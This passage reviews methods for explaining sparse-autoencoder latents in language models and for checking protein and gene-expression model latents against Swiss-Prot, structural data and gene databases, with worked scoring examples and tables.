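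In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe a possible real case of a subject model lacking a distinction. A user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B for the best small model to build a chatbot, and it recommended MiniLM, which turns text into vectors and cannot write replies. The researchers read Gemma's activations with a natural-language autoencoder, a model trained to describe activation vectors in words. None of the descriptions mentioned the difference between models that encode text and models that generate it. A second language model estimated the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if reminded that the chatbot must answer in natural language. After reading the descriptions, it lowered that probability from 0.50 to 0.25. Gemma's recommendation did not change when the reminder was given.

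This example is suggestive at best. The autoencoder may have failed to capture the distinction, and Gemma might have drawn it correctly if asked directly, since a model can contain information that it doesn't use in a particular reply.

### Training a model to explain its own latents

If not knowing the subject model's internal workings limits an explainer, the subject model itself might be the best explainer available. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) called this the privileged access hypothesis in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* and tested it mainly on Llama 3.1 8B.

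Li and colleagues give their explainers a latent's direction instead of examples of activating text. They insert the direction into the explainer's input as if it were a word, ask what it means, and train the explainer to produce the explanation stored on Neuronpedia. The training loss is the usual one for language models, the negative log-probability of the words in that explanation. The latents came from published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B with about 131,000 latents per layer. Li and colleagues held out 50 latents from each of 31 layers, 1,550 in total, for testing.

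The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to explain itself and trained four other models to explain it. Llama 3 8B is its immediate predecessor and has the same architecture. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is Llama 3.1 8B after further training to follow instructions. Llama 3.1 70B is a much larger model in the same family, and Qwen3-8B is a model of similar size from Alibaba. For the 70B model and Qwen, the researchers also trained a linear map for each layer to convert Llama 3.1 8B's directions into the explainer's coordinates.

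Li and colleagues mainly evaluated the explanations in two ways: GPT-4.1-mini compared each new explanation with Neuronpedia's on a scale from 0 to 1, and a simulator predicted activations from the explanation, as in the method of Bills and colleagues. They also tested the explainers on full activation vectors, which were not in the explainers' training data. The table multiplies all scores by 100. Its last column gives the correlation between the activation patterns of the explainer and Llama 3.1 8B along the same SAE directions.

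| Explainer | Agreement with labels | Simulation, latents | Simulation, full activations | Similarity to Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 93.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 88.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, map fitted beforehand | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 54.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, map started at random | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | – |
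| Qwen3-8B, map started at random | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 0.1 |
| Label of the nearest training latent | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | – |

Training clearly improved Llama 3.1 8B's explanations. The trained model also did much better than a rule that copied the label of the most similar training latent, so it had learned to do more than look up existing labels. Its explanations even scored slightly higher on simulation than the Neuronpedia labels, which scored 43.3. This is possible because individual labels contain errors that partly cancel out over a large training set.

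The evidence that Llama 3.1 8B explains itself best is less clear. On its own SAE latents, it was no better than its predecessor, and the 70B model matched it on simulation once the map had a good starting point. It had a large lead over the 70B model and Qwen only on full activations, where its predecessor again did about as well. When the researchers used Gemma 2 9B as the subject model, its instruction-tuned version explained it with 57% agreement, compared with 43% for Gemma 2 9B itself and 34% for Llama 3.1 8B. Close relatives of a model seem to explain it well, and the model itself has no consistent advantage over them.

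### Shared coordinates or shared knowledge?

Li and colleagues argue that the similarity between the activations of the explainer and the subject model predicts how good the explanations will be, but they plot this relationship without giving a coefficient. Across the four explainers with a similarity value, excluding Llama 3.1 8B itself, the correlation between similarity and score is about 0.99 for full activations and 0.66 for simulation on latents. Four models are too few for a reliable estimate, particularly when three belong to the Llama family and the fourth is very different.

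Qwen could represent the same concepts as Llama despite the near-zero similarity, because this measure shows no similarity when two models arrange their axes differently. Qwen may therefore represent the concept a latent stands for but be unable to interpret the direction Llama uses for it.

The map's starting values can greatly affect an explainer's score, as Li and colleagues found with two versions of the 70B explainer. In one, they first fitted the map so that Llama 3.1 8B's activations on web text landed close to the 70B model's activations for the same text. In the other, the map started with random values. Both versions had the same initial knowledge of the world, but the fitted map raised the simulation score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8. Li and colleagues never fitted a map for Qwen, so its deficit reflects both the difficulty of translating Llama's directions and any lack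 of insight into Llama.

This would also explain why a model needs so little data to learn to explain itself. With 1,024 training latents per layer, 0.8% of the full set, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final agreement with the labels, compared with 35% for Qwen. Llama already used the representations it was explaining, whereas Qwen would have had to learn to translate them into its own while learning the task.

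Li and colleagues examined 100 explanations that the judge had scored zero and attributed only about 27% of these scores to plain errors by the explainer. They attributed about 44% to wrong or vague Neuronpedia labels, 11% to the judge and 18% to latents that fired on fewer than 0.001% of tokens, too rarely to provide enough examples. For example, one latent fired on phrases such as "rather than", and the explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts, but the explanation scored zero because the Neuronpedia label referred to technical terms about computation.

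The automated judge is also imperfect. One person who had not seen the explanations before judged which explanation in each of 100 pairs fitted its label better. This person and the judge agreed exactly on 64 pairs and chose opposite explanations on 3. The published agreement of 81% includes partial credit for near misses, such as when the person rated a pair as a tie and the judge rated one explanation slightly better.

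### A study that found no privileged access

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models could predict their own behaviour. They showed a model one of its past replies and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would have changed what it did. To find the correct answer, they edited the prompt and sampled new replies. They counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was at most 15 points. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 replies, but in 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

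They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on this task, each once with 23,944 questions about its own behaviour and once with the same number about the other model's. A model with privileged access should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could after training on the same data, but neither model did.

This does not contradict Li and colleagues' results on latents, because the tasks differ. A model that explains latents must interpret a direction from another network, which is hard if the coordinates are unfamiliar. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, both models read ordinary text, so neither had to interpret directions from another network.

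The result conflicts with another experiment by Li and colleagues, in which the models also read only text. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict how Qwen's answer would change without the hint. Qwen predicted its own answers exactly in 83% of cases, while Llama predicted Qwen's answers exactly in 58%. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that a model needs more training data before privileged access appears across such varied behaviours.

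A model can be better than another model at predicting its own answers without reading its internal states. In a third task, Li and colleagues replaced some of Qwen's activations on one prompt with activations from another prompt, then trained Qwen and Llama to predict Qwen's new answer. Qwen was right 64% of the time and Llama 54%. Qwen still reached 60% when it was trained without the replacement activation, so more than half of its lead remained, possibly because it already tended to produce the answers it was trained to predict.

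Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether explanations of latents would help an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, predict the effect of an edit. Claude could look up the 15 most active latents at each of up to 32 tokens, together with their written explanations, but it predicted no better than when it read the conversation alone. The output of the tools in this study usually mentioned both the concept and the behaviour but almost never a causal link between them, so it could show which concepts were active in the subject model but rarely how the model used them.

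### Testing hypotheses on the latent

An explainer that sees only ten texts can only guess how a latent would respond to others. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can test its guesses. The agent reads the ten strongest examples for a latent, proposes several explanations and writes a new sentence to test each one. It runs the sentence through the subject model and measures the latent's activation. Depending on the result, it accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or tries a different sentence.

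Neuronpedia's explanation for one latent was English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". Another latent fired on locks in program code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once. It did not fire when SAGE tested a sentence about a man locking a door. The original examples alone could not have ruled out these broader explanations.

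Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on three subject models, at four layers each. They measured generative accuracy, the share of sentences written from an explanation that activate the latent to at least half its highest known value, and predictive accuracy, the correlation between simulated and real activations. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and layer, SAGE raised generative accuracy from 0.30 to 0.59 and predictive accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71.

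GPT-5 wrote the explanations for both methods, so SAGE's advantage must come from the additional evidence or the extra steps in which GPT-5 could revise its answer, not from a more knowledgeable explainer. This matches the test for unrepresentative examples in the kidney stone case, where the explainer stays the same and the evidence improves. The size of the gain is uncertain because only ten latents were tested per layer.

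The larger gain was in generative accuracy, which is also closer to what SAGE does. SAGE uses the latent's measured activation as its reference, which protects it from errors in older labels. But GPT-5 chooses which sentences to test. If it does not know that urolithiasis means kidney stones, it is unlikely to try the word, and more testing will not supply that knowledge.

### Rewarding explanations that activate the latent

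SAGE repeats its experiments for every latent. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, used similar experiments to train an explainer that can then work without them. Their explainer is the instruction-tuned version of the subject model, and it receives the latent's direction v as an addition to its own activation h at one position:

h′ = h + (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) v

The fraction gives the added direction the same length as h, so that the explainer neither overlooks it nor loses everything else.

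He et al. first trained the explainer on Neuronpedia's explanations. For each latent in a new set, the explainer then wrote several candidate explanations, and another language model wrote texts to match each one. A candidate's score was the highest activation that any of its texts produced in the latent. The researchers then trained the explainer with direct preference optimization, which raised the probability of high-scoring candidates relative to low-scoring ones. They carried out two rounds of this.

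The explanations for one latent in Llama 3.1 8B became more precise over the explainer's training. After imitation training alone, the explanation covered naval ships and their specifications, and none of the texts written from it activated the latent. After the first round, the explanation covered shipbuilding, ship classes and their fates, and 80% of the texts activated the latent. After the second, it mentioned the commissioning of Royal Navy ships and the cancellation of some of them, and all of the texts activated the latent.

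The table compares generative accuracy, in percent, for three sets of Neuronpedia explanations of the same latents. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, wrote the default explanations.

| Subject model | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first layer tested | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, second layer tested | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 54.5 |
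| Llama 3.1 8B, first layer tested | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second layer tested | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, first layer tested | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, second layer tested | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 26.6 |

The difference in scores between GPT-4o-mini and the two newer explainers is fairly good evidence that the choice of explainer can limit a score. For the two smaller subject models, the newer explainers raised generative accuracy by about 18 to 22 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Gemma 2 27B, and GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini at one layer. These figures do not show whether the newer models knew more concepts or were better at spotting a pattern in the examples.

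He and colleagues give the example of a latent in Gemma 2 9B that responds to the programming language Dart and its software libraries. Neuronpedia's default explanation, written by GPT-4o-mini, was coding syntax related to web development or programming instructions. A text based on that explanation, about a button on a web page, produced an activation of 0. SAEExplainer's explanation named Dart and several of its components, and a text based on it produced an activation of 135.54, higher than the previous maximum on Neuronpedia, 80.59. The poor default explanation doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini was unfamiliar with Dart, because the model could have recognised Dart in the examples and still chosen a vague description.

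The training score uses only the highest activation, so a candidate can succeed even if only one text happens to activate the latent. In the "don't stop" example, the broad explanation "the word 'stop'" would get full marks as soon as one text contained "don't stop". The narrow explanation, which covers only requests, would also get full marks, because the score doesn't penalize it for failing to predict other firings. Generative accuracy counts every text, so it reveals the problem with the broad explanation but not the narrow one.

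SAEExplainer therefore still depends on outside references. It starts from Neuronpedia's explanations and uses the latent's activation as its reward, but another model must have learned enough about the concept to write suitable texts. If that model's training data contained no Dart code, a correct explanation could score zero. He and colleagues have tested only explainers with the same architecture as the subject model, so the problem of translating between coordinates remains unsolved.

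### Reading explanations from directions

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a similar explainer without activation feedback. The method adds a latent's decoder direction to the activations of a Gemma 3 model at the layer where the SAE was trained. It then trains only the later layers to produce an explanation, which leaves the coordinates up to that layer unchanged. As in Li and colleagues' method, the explainer is not given the texts on which the latent fires.

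Reference agreement is the share of explanations that a language model judges to match Neuronpedia's. With 12,000 training examples and a layer about a quarter of the way through each model, agreement was 20% for the model with 1 billion parameters, 33% for the one with 4 billion and 48% for the one with 27 billion. Each model explained latents from its own SAE, so the increase may reflect clearer latents in the larger models as well as better explainers.

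Meng and colleagues also had the 27-billion-parameter explainer describe latents from the smaller models, using a linear map fitted on ordinary text. This holds the latents constant and changes the explainer. Agreement rose from 17.6% to 18.2% for the smallest model's latents and fell from 37.6% to 32.8% for the middle model's. Either the larger explainer's extra knowledge helped little with these latents, or the map lost about as much as that knowledge added. The map did preserve some meaning, since an untrained explainer reached less than 2% on latents from its own model.

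With 48,000 training examples, the largest explainer reached 52% agreement on unseen latents. It reached 64% on a different SAE for the same layer without further training, so it had not merely memorised one SAE's latents. When the researchers added a direction for love and enthusiasm and a direction for coffee at the same time, the explainer produced "love of coffee".

These percentages apply to a selected group of latents. A language model first removed explanations that were vague or did not fit the activating texts, and Meng and colleagues drew both the training and the test latents from those whose explanations remained. The test therefore excluded latents that nobody had managed to explain, for which a new method would be most useful.

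Agreement with Neuronpedia also does not show that an explanation is correct, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. For one latent, Neuronpedia's explanation referred to lasting, enduring or eternal states, while SAEVerbalizer's was "forever". The latent's strongest activation was always on the word "forever", so SAEVerbalizer's explanation was more precise, but a comparison with Neuronpedia could have counted it as an error. SAEVerbalizer no longer needs activating texts for each latent, but it learned its vocabulary from explanations that an earlier model had written from such texts. If the earlier model could not name a concept, the training data would have no correct label for it.

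### When the concepts need a specialist

Training the subject model on specialist text is one way to address gaps in its knowledge. Bouchacourt and Brison compared a general text embedder with a version trained further on clinical data. The clinical version was slightly worse at ranking relevant passages for medical questions (52.5 out of 100, compared with 53.1). The general embedder still scored higher after the researchers trained an expanded but non-sparse version of their autoencoder on each. Specialist training therefore did not improve ranking here, though a ranking score does not show whether the clinical embedder had a richer set of concepts.

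Judging the labels also requires knowledge. One test question asks which laboratory tests newborns need while taking oral retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The SAE ranked the passage with the answer 23rd. Latents labelled "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" favoured a less useful passage that mentioned these subjects more explicitly. Only a latent labelled "infant health" favoured the passage with the answer.

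A reader without medical training would probably accept all four labels. But the published excerpt from the correct passage refers to children, and a paediatrician would want to know whether the latent distinguishes newborns from older children, who may need different doses and tests. Bouchacourt and Brison chose these four latents because the latents did most to separate the two passages, so the example cannot show how reliable the labels are in general. Specialists would have to judge a random sample of latents to test that, using passages that include synonyms, such as "urolithiasis", and closely related conditions.

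## Protein features checked against the Swiss-Prot annotations

Biologists have already done much of the specialist labelling for proteins that Bouchacourt and Brison's medical latents still lack. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each position in the chain is called a residue. Each amino acid has a letter, so a protein can be written as a string such as MALWMRLL. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings, typically by predicting letters that its developers have hidden, without any description of what the proteins do.

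Curators of Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the UniProt database, record which residues bind a metal, which take part in a chemical reaction and which belong to a domain, a part of the protein with its own structure or function. Text rarely comes with annotations like these. A film review usually has one label for the whole text, and ontologies of everyday concepts mostly list concepts without marking where they occur in a passage. Because Swiss-Prot labels individual positions, a researcher can check residue by residue whether a latent fires in the right place, without needing a language model to write or score an explanation.

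### Scoring a latent that marks part of a domain

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained ReLU SAEs on all six layers of the 8-million-parameter version of ESM-2, a protein language model. The model's activation vectors have 320 entries, and each SAE had 10,240 latents. As a reference, they converted the annotations of 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins into yes-or-no labels for every residue. They kept 433 concepts that occurred often enough to test, including binding sites, domains and short patterns called motifs. They used half of the proteins to match latents with concepts and the other half to confirm the matches.

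They divided each latent's activations by the highest value it reached on these proteins, then counted the latent as firing wherever the result was above a threshold. For each pair of latent and concept, they tried five thresholds between 0 and 0.8 and kept the one with the highest F1.

Ordinary F1 scores many latents too low here because they fire on only part of the region the curators marked. For example, one latent fires on two positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It fired on both in all 45 domains tested and nowhere else, so its precision was perfect. But each domain is hundreds of residues long, so its recall was 0.011 and its F1 would be about 0.02.

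Simon and Zou therefore counted precision by residue and recall by domain:

precision = marked residues inside an annotated domain / all marked residues

adapted recall = annotated domains with at least one marked residue / all annotated domains

The adapted recall of the tyrosine recombinase latent is 1, and so is its F1.

Suppose two proteins each have one annotated domain of 20 residues, for 40 annotated residues in total. The table compares four invented latents under both kinds of recall.

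| Residues the latent marks | Precision | Ordinary recall | Ordinary F1 | Adapted recall | Adapted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in each domain | 1.00 | 6/40 = 0.15 | 0.26 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All 20 in each domain | 1.00 | 40/40 = 1.00 | 1.00 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 in one domain, none in the other | 1.00 | 3/40 = 0.08 | 0.14 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 in each domain and 6 elsewhere | 0.50 | 6/40 = 0.15 | 0.23 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.67 |

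Adapted recall no longer penalizes a latent for being narrow, but it does not show how narrow the latent is. A latent that activates on three residues of a domain and one that activates on the whole domain both score 1 and receive the same label.

A latent counted as matched if its adapted F1 was above 0.5 on both halves of the data. This threshold is fairly low, since a latent that marks at least one residue in every annotated domain passes if more than a third of the residues it marks are in those domains.

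Long domains are also easy to hit by chance. A latent that fired at random on 1% of residues would fire in about 87% of domains with 200 residues. Its precision would normally be too low for a match, because only a small share of its firings would be inside the right kind of domain. But if a concept covered 40% of all residues, the random latent would have a precision of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.55, enough to count as a match. The adapted score therefore needs a control to show that such chance matches are rare.

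### Far more matches than neurons

At the best layer, 2,548 latents matched a concept. No layer had more than 46 matching neurons. The latents covered 143 different concepts and the neurons 15.

The first comparison makes the SAE look better than it is because an SAE has 32 times as many latents as the layer has neurons. As a share of all units, the best results are about 25% for latents and 14% for neurons. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to neurons. Simon and Zou rescaled each neuron's values to run from 0 to 1 and looked only for high values, so they would have missed a neuron whose value drops when a concept is present. They also trained 20 SAEs for each layer and chose the one that matched the concepts best, but had only one set of neurons to test. The difference in the number of concepts, 143 against 15, is harder to explain this way, though having more units to choose from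 must have helped the SAE there too.

As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices, which destroyed what the model had learned, and trained new SAEs on the shuffled models. None of the latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so random hits on long domains cannot explain the original matches, and neither can the number of latents (10,240) alone. Hundreds of latents in the shuffled models did respond to a single kind of amino acid, such as glycine. A shuffled model still preserves the identity of each input amino acid, and an SAE can recover it, much as SAEs trained on randomised text models can pick up patterns in the text itself.

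A latent can match an annotation and still have a label that doesn't fit. Three latents with similar decoder directions received the label "TBDR beta-barrel". A beta barrel is a protein sheet rolled into a tube, and TBDRs are a family of bacterial receptors with this shape. One latent fired almost only on TBDRs and had an F1 score of 0.998. The other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, responded to beta barrels in general. They matched the label because TBDRs are beta barrels, but the label is too narrow for them.

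### A missing annotation counts as an error

Experts have to find, check and record each annotation, so any curated reference is incomplete. Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, note that a database of short protein motifs contained only about 350 in 2025. If a latent fires correctly on a site that nobody has annotated, the firing counts as a mistake.

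Suppose a motif occurs 100 times in the test proteins and a perfect latent marks one residue in each occurrence. If Swiss-Prot lists 60 of these occurrences, the latent's precision is 0.60, but its adapted recall is still 1 because recall counts only annotated cases. Its F1 is 0.75. If Swiss-Prot lists only 30, F1 falls to 0.46 and the perfect latent counts as unmatched. If missing annotations are the reference's only errors, the score is a lower bound on how well the latent fits the concept.

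Simon and Zou found apparent errors of this kind. One latent marks a single residue in the Nudix box, a motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins on which it fired strongly had the Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. The exception had a sequence closely resembling the others around the marked residue, and InterPro, another protein database, lists a Nudix motif for it. A second latent revealed a missing domain annotation in the same way. These examples show that some firings counted as false positives are correct, but they were selected, so they can't be used to estimate how many.

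Even a latent that detects a concept perfectly can go unmatched if that concept was not on the list. The 433 concepts left out some Swiss-Prot annotations, such as the parts of a protein that cross a cell membrane and the regions that bind DNA. Fewer than 20% of latents across the layers had a label, and some of the rest could represent omitted concepts.

Three unlabelled latents with similar decoder directions illustrate another gap. Simon and Zou looked at the proteins that activated them and found that all three fired at specific sites in glycosyltransferases, enzymes that transfer sugars from one molecule to another. The latents differed in which of these enzymes activated them most and in the exact positions where they fired. For one such latent, Swiss-Prot described most of the activating proteins as glycosyltransferases in its text but did not annotate their binding sites. One protein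 did have annotated binding sites, right next to the residues where the latent fired. Simon and Zou suggest that the other proteins have binding sites in the corresponding positions, but nobody has confirmed this.

### Descriptions written by a language model

To cover the unmatched latents, Simon and Zou applied the explain-and-predict method used for text. For each of 1,200 randomly chosen latents, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table of proteins with different levels of activation and their Swiss-Prot records. Claude wrote a description of the latent, then used it to predict the latent's highest activation in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.72.

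The quality of a latent's description was barely correlated with how well the latent matched a concept (0.11), and many latents without a match were about as easy to describe as those with one. The description of one of the glycosyltransferase latents mentioned the domains that bind sugar-carrying molecules, and the activations predicted from it had a correlation of 0.80 with the real ones.

These scores measure less than the residue-level matches do. Claude predicted one number per protein, so it could score well by recognising the right enzyme family without identifying which residues activate the latent. It also read each protein's name, family and function from Swiss-Prot before predicting. The descriptions therefore depend on the same database as the matches, although they use much more of it.

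### More labels can mean fewer concepts

A higher share of labeled latents does not always mean that an SAE covers more biology. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a general language model, to predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins and answer questions about their function. The resulting model, RumiFold, receives activation vectors from ESM-C, a protein language model kept frozen during training, instead of the amino acids themselves.

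Lu and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the stored representations that RumiFold uses to answer questions, both before and after training RumiFold to predict terms from the Gene Ontology, a curated vocabulary for what genes and proteins do. For comparison, they also trained an SAE on the ESM-C vectors. They tested the latents against 562 concepts for residues and 8,714 for whole proteins. A latent received a label only if it predicted a concept on new proteins better than an untrained SAE of the same size did. The table also gives the number of concepts that had their own latent.

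| SAE trained on | Latents with a label | Domains, repeats and motifs (of 179) | Binding sites (of 141) | Active sites (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-C vectors | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| RumiFold, before Gene Ontology training | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
| RumiFold, after Gene Ontology training | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| Nothing (untrained SAE) | 1.1% | – | – | – |

The SAE on ESM-C had the highest share of labelled latents but covered the fewest concepts in all three groups. Most of its labelled latents detected protein families. RumiFold's SAE had fewer labelled latents, but nearly three times as many active sites had a latent of their own. Ranking SAEs by the share of labelled latents would therefore favour the one on ESM-C, even though the one on RumiFold would be the better choice for a researcher looking for the residues that carry out a reaction.

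Simon and Zou shuffled the subject model's weights, which tests whether matches depend on what that model has learned. Lu and colleagues instead left the subject model intact and used an untrained SAE, which tests whether training the SAE adds anything. The difference between 13.7% and 1.1% suggests that training adds a lot.

The 13.7% cannot be compared directly with the 25% at Simon and Zou's best layer, because the subject models, the concepts and the rules for a match all differ. Lu and colleagues also count a missing annotation as a negative and describe their label scores as lower bounds. Most of the labelled latents detect a family or domain by firing on a few residues of each member. Only about one in a hundred responds to residues with a specific chemical role, such as the histidines that bind the molecule ubiquinone (F1 of 0.96) or the cysteines that form bonds with one another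 (0.75).

### Using the shape of the protein as the reference

A protein's shape can serve as a reference even where curators have added no annotations. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, tested whether a protein's local shape predicts where a latent fires. They trained ReLU SAEs on three layers of the same small ESM-2 model. For every residue, they took the 21-residue stretch around it from a structure predicted by AlphaFold and summarised it in 44 numbers. Most measure shape, such as how much the chain bends and twists and which residues are close together, and a few describe the mix of amino acids. They then trained a classifier for each latent to predict from these numbers whether the latent would fire.

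A match counted as significant if the classifier did better on the real activations than on activations shuffled among the residues of the same protein. The table compares this criterion with the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which summarises precision over all levels of recall. A random classifier would score about 0.01 here.

| Layer of ESM-2 | Latents with a significant match | Of these, PR-AUC above 0.3 | Of these, PR-AUC above 0.6 |
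|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 93% | 18.3% | 6.1% |
| 6 | 94% | 8.1% | 1.6% |

Local shape is related to nearly every latent but predicts few of them well. With enough residues, even a very weak relation is statistically significant, so the 93% at layer 4 does not mean researchers can explain 93% of its latents. Setlur and colleagues make this distinction and focus on latents with a PR-AUC above 0.3.

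Their method also helps distinguish latents that share a database label. Four latents at layer 4 matched the same InterPro domain, a region that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. On one protein with this domain, two of the latents fired on different sections of one group of helices, the third on the links between this group and the next, and the fourth on the next group. In 80.6% of comparisons on shared proteins, the latents had no marked residue in common. A single label would hide these differences, as adapted recall does in the 20-residue example.

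The analysis may be somewhat circular because the structures came from AlphaFold, which was trained on many of the same kinds of sequence as ESM-2. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated the analysis on a small set of experimentally determined structures. They also deleted some latents and looked at which residues ESM-2 then predicted to be in contact. For one latent associated with contacts between distant parts of the chain, the predictions changed steadily as they removed more of its activation. This shows that the latent affects ESM-2's predictions, which a match with an annotation cannot show.

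### Matching genes without finding regulation

Models of gene expression allow a similar test with different references. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained TopK SAEs on all 18 layers of Geneformer and all 12 layers of scGPT. Both models take as input the genes that are active in a single cell, so each token is a gene. In total, 82,525 latents in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT were live, meaning they fired at least once on a test sample.

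For each live latent, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and checked whether they overlapped more than expected by chance with any group of genes in five databases. The databases list genes that work in the same process, proteins that interact, and genes that control other genes. He found at least one matching group for 52.4% of Geneformer's latents and 31.0% of scGPT's. The two figures come from different kinds of cells, so the gap may not be due to the models.

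This is a much easier test to pass than an F1 above 0.5. Suppose a database lists 100 of 10,000 genes for a process, and five of a latent's top 20 genes are on the list. An overlap that large has about a 1 in 800,000 probability of arising by chance, so the match would remain significant after correction for testing thousands of groups. But the precision would be 5/20, the recall 5/100 and the F1 only 0.08. For a matched latent in this atlas, 15 of its top 20 genes could have no known connection to its label.

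Kendiukhov tested whether the labels describe what the latents do by deleting 50 well-labelled latents, one at a time, from one layer of Geneformer. For the median latent, predictions changed 2.36 times as much for genes that fitted the label as for other genes. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, which gives no sign of a specific effect, but the test used the same placeholder value for every gene's activity and was probably too weak to detect one.

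The latents did much worse on gene regulation. A transcription factor is a protein that switches other genes on or off, and biologists have recorded many of its targets. Kendiukhov used data from an experiment that suppressed one gene at a time in cells. For 92 of 100 genes, suppression changed the activation of at least one latent. But the latents that responded corresponded to the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors among them. With SAEs trained on a wider variety of cells, the figure was 5 of 48, and none of the original three was among the five. This lack of overlap suggests that most of the matches were due to chance.

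Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes are active together but very little about which genes control which. A related analysis of the two models' attention weights supported this conclusion. The SAE result alone is weaker evidence, because on average only two or three latents responded to a suppressed gene, which left few chances to find a match, and because the database of targets is far from complete.

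An SAE could also miss regulation that the subject model represents. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, simulated gene activity from known hidden variables and trained an ordinary autoencoder on it. Linear regression on the autoencoder's representation could partly recover even the hidden variables furthest from the data. SAEs trained on the same representation had latents that closely followed the simulated gene counts and the hidden variables directly behind them, but none that represented the furthest variables. If regulation lies equally far from the data in real cells, a lack of regulatory latents would not prove that Geneformer has learned nothing about regulation.

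### What an unmatched latent could be

About half of Geneformer's latents, and most of ESM-2's and RumiFold's, matched nothing in these references. Some could represent biology that no database has recorded. Others could divide a known concept more finely than the database does, as the four latents for parts of one domain do. The rest could be noise or meaningless by-products of SAE training.

Kendiukhov tried to rule out the possibility that unmatched latents are noise by checking whether they tend to fire together with matched ones. Between 95% and 98.5% of the unmatched latents belonged to a group that included matched latents. But each layer had only 6 to 12 groups, which together contained at least 96% of its latents, so almost any latent would have passed this test. Kendiukhov accepts that sharing a group with matched latents does not make a latent biologically meaningful.

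A better way to test for noise would be to check whether a latent's pattern holds in proteins that are not closely related. Related proteins share many residues because they have a common ancestor, so a latent can look consistent within one family without marking anything important. Researchers could describe the pattern using some families and predict where the latent fires in others. They could do the same for latents from a shuffled model and from an untrained SAE. If an unmatched latent is no more predictable than those, there is little reason to think it represents anything.

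For latents that pass, protein structures and more detailed databases can show whether the pattern is part of a known concept. A latent that always marks the same part of an annotated domain probably represents a finer concept. A latent that marks similar sites in proteins with no relevant annotation may represent unrecorded biology, which only an experiment can confirm. A laboratory could change the marked residues and measure whether the protein still works, then do the same with equally conserved residues that the latent does not mark.

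*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* compared latents with the measured melting temperatures of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Latents associated with high melting temperatures marked several features known to make nanobodies stable, along with other residues that had no previously described role. Changing these other residues and measuring the melting temperature again would show whether they affect stability.

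An easier check would be to take a Swiss-Prot release from several years ago, list the unannotated sites that a latent marks, and count how many have since been annotated. Lu and colleagues did something similar for one human protein, TMEM68, using RumiFold's attention instead of SAE latents. They kept the protein and its relatives out of most of the training, and RumiFold still gave the most attention to the residue that experiments in 2023 had shown to be essential. They point out that a comparison with related enzymes would have suggested the same residue. Researchers should therefore credit a latent with finding unrecorded biology only if it predicts new annotations better than such a comparison does.

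## Ontologies and concept hierarchies for text features

Unlike Swiss-Prot, ontologies of everyday concepts rarely mark where their concepts, called classes, occur. To compare latents with such an ontology, researchers write texts about classes such as "author" and "person", run the subject model on them and record which latents fire.

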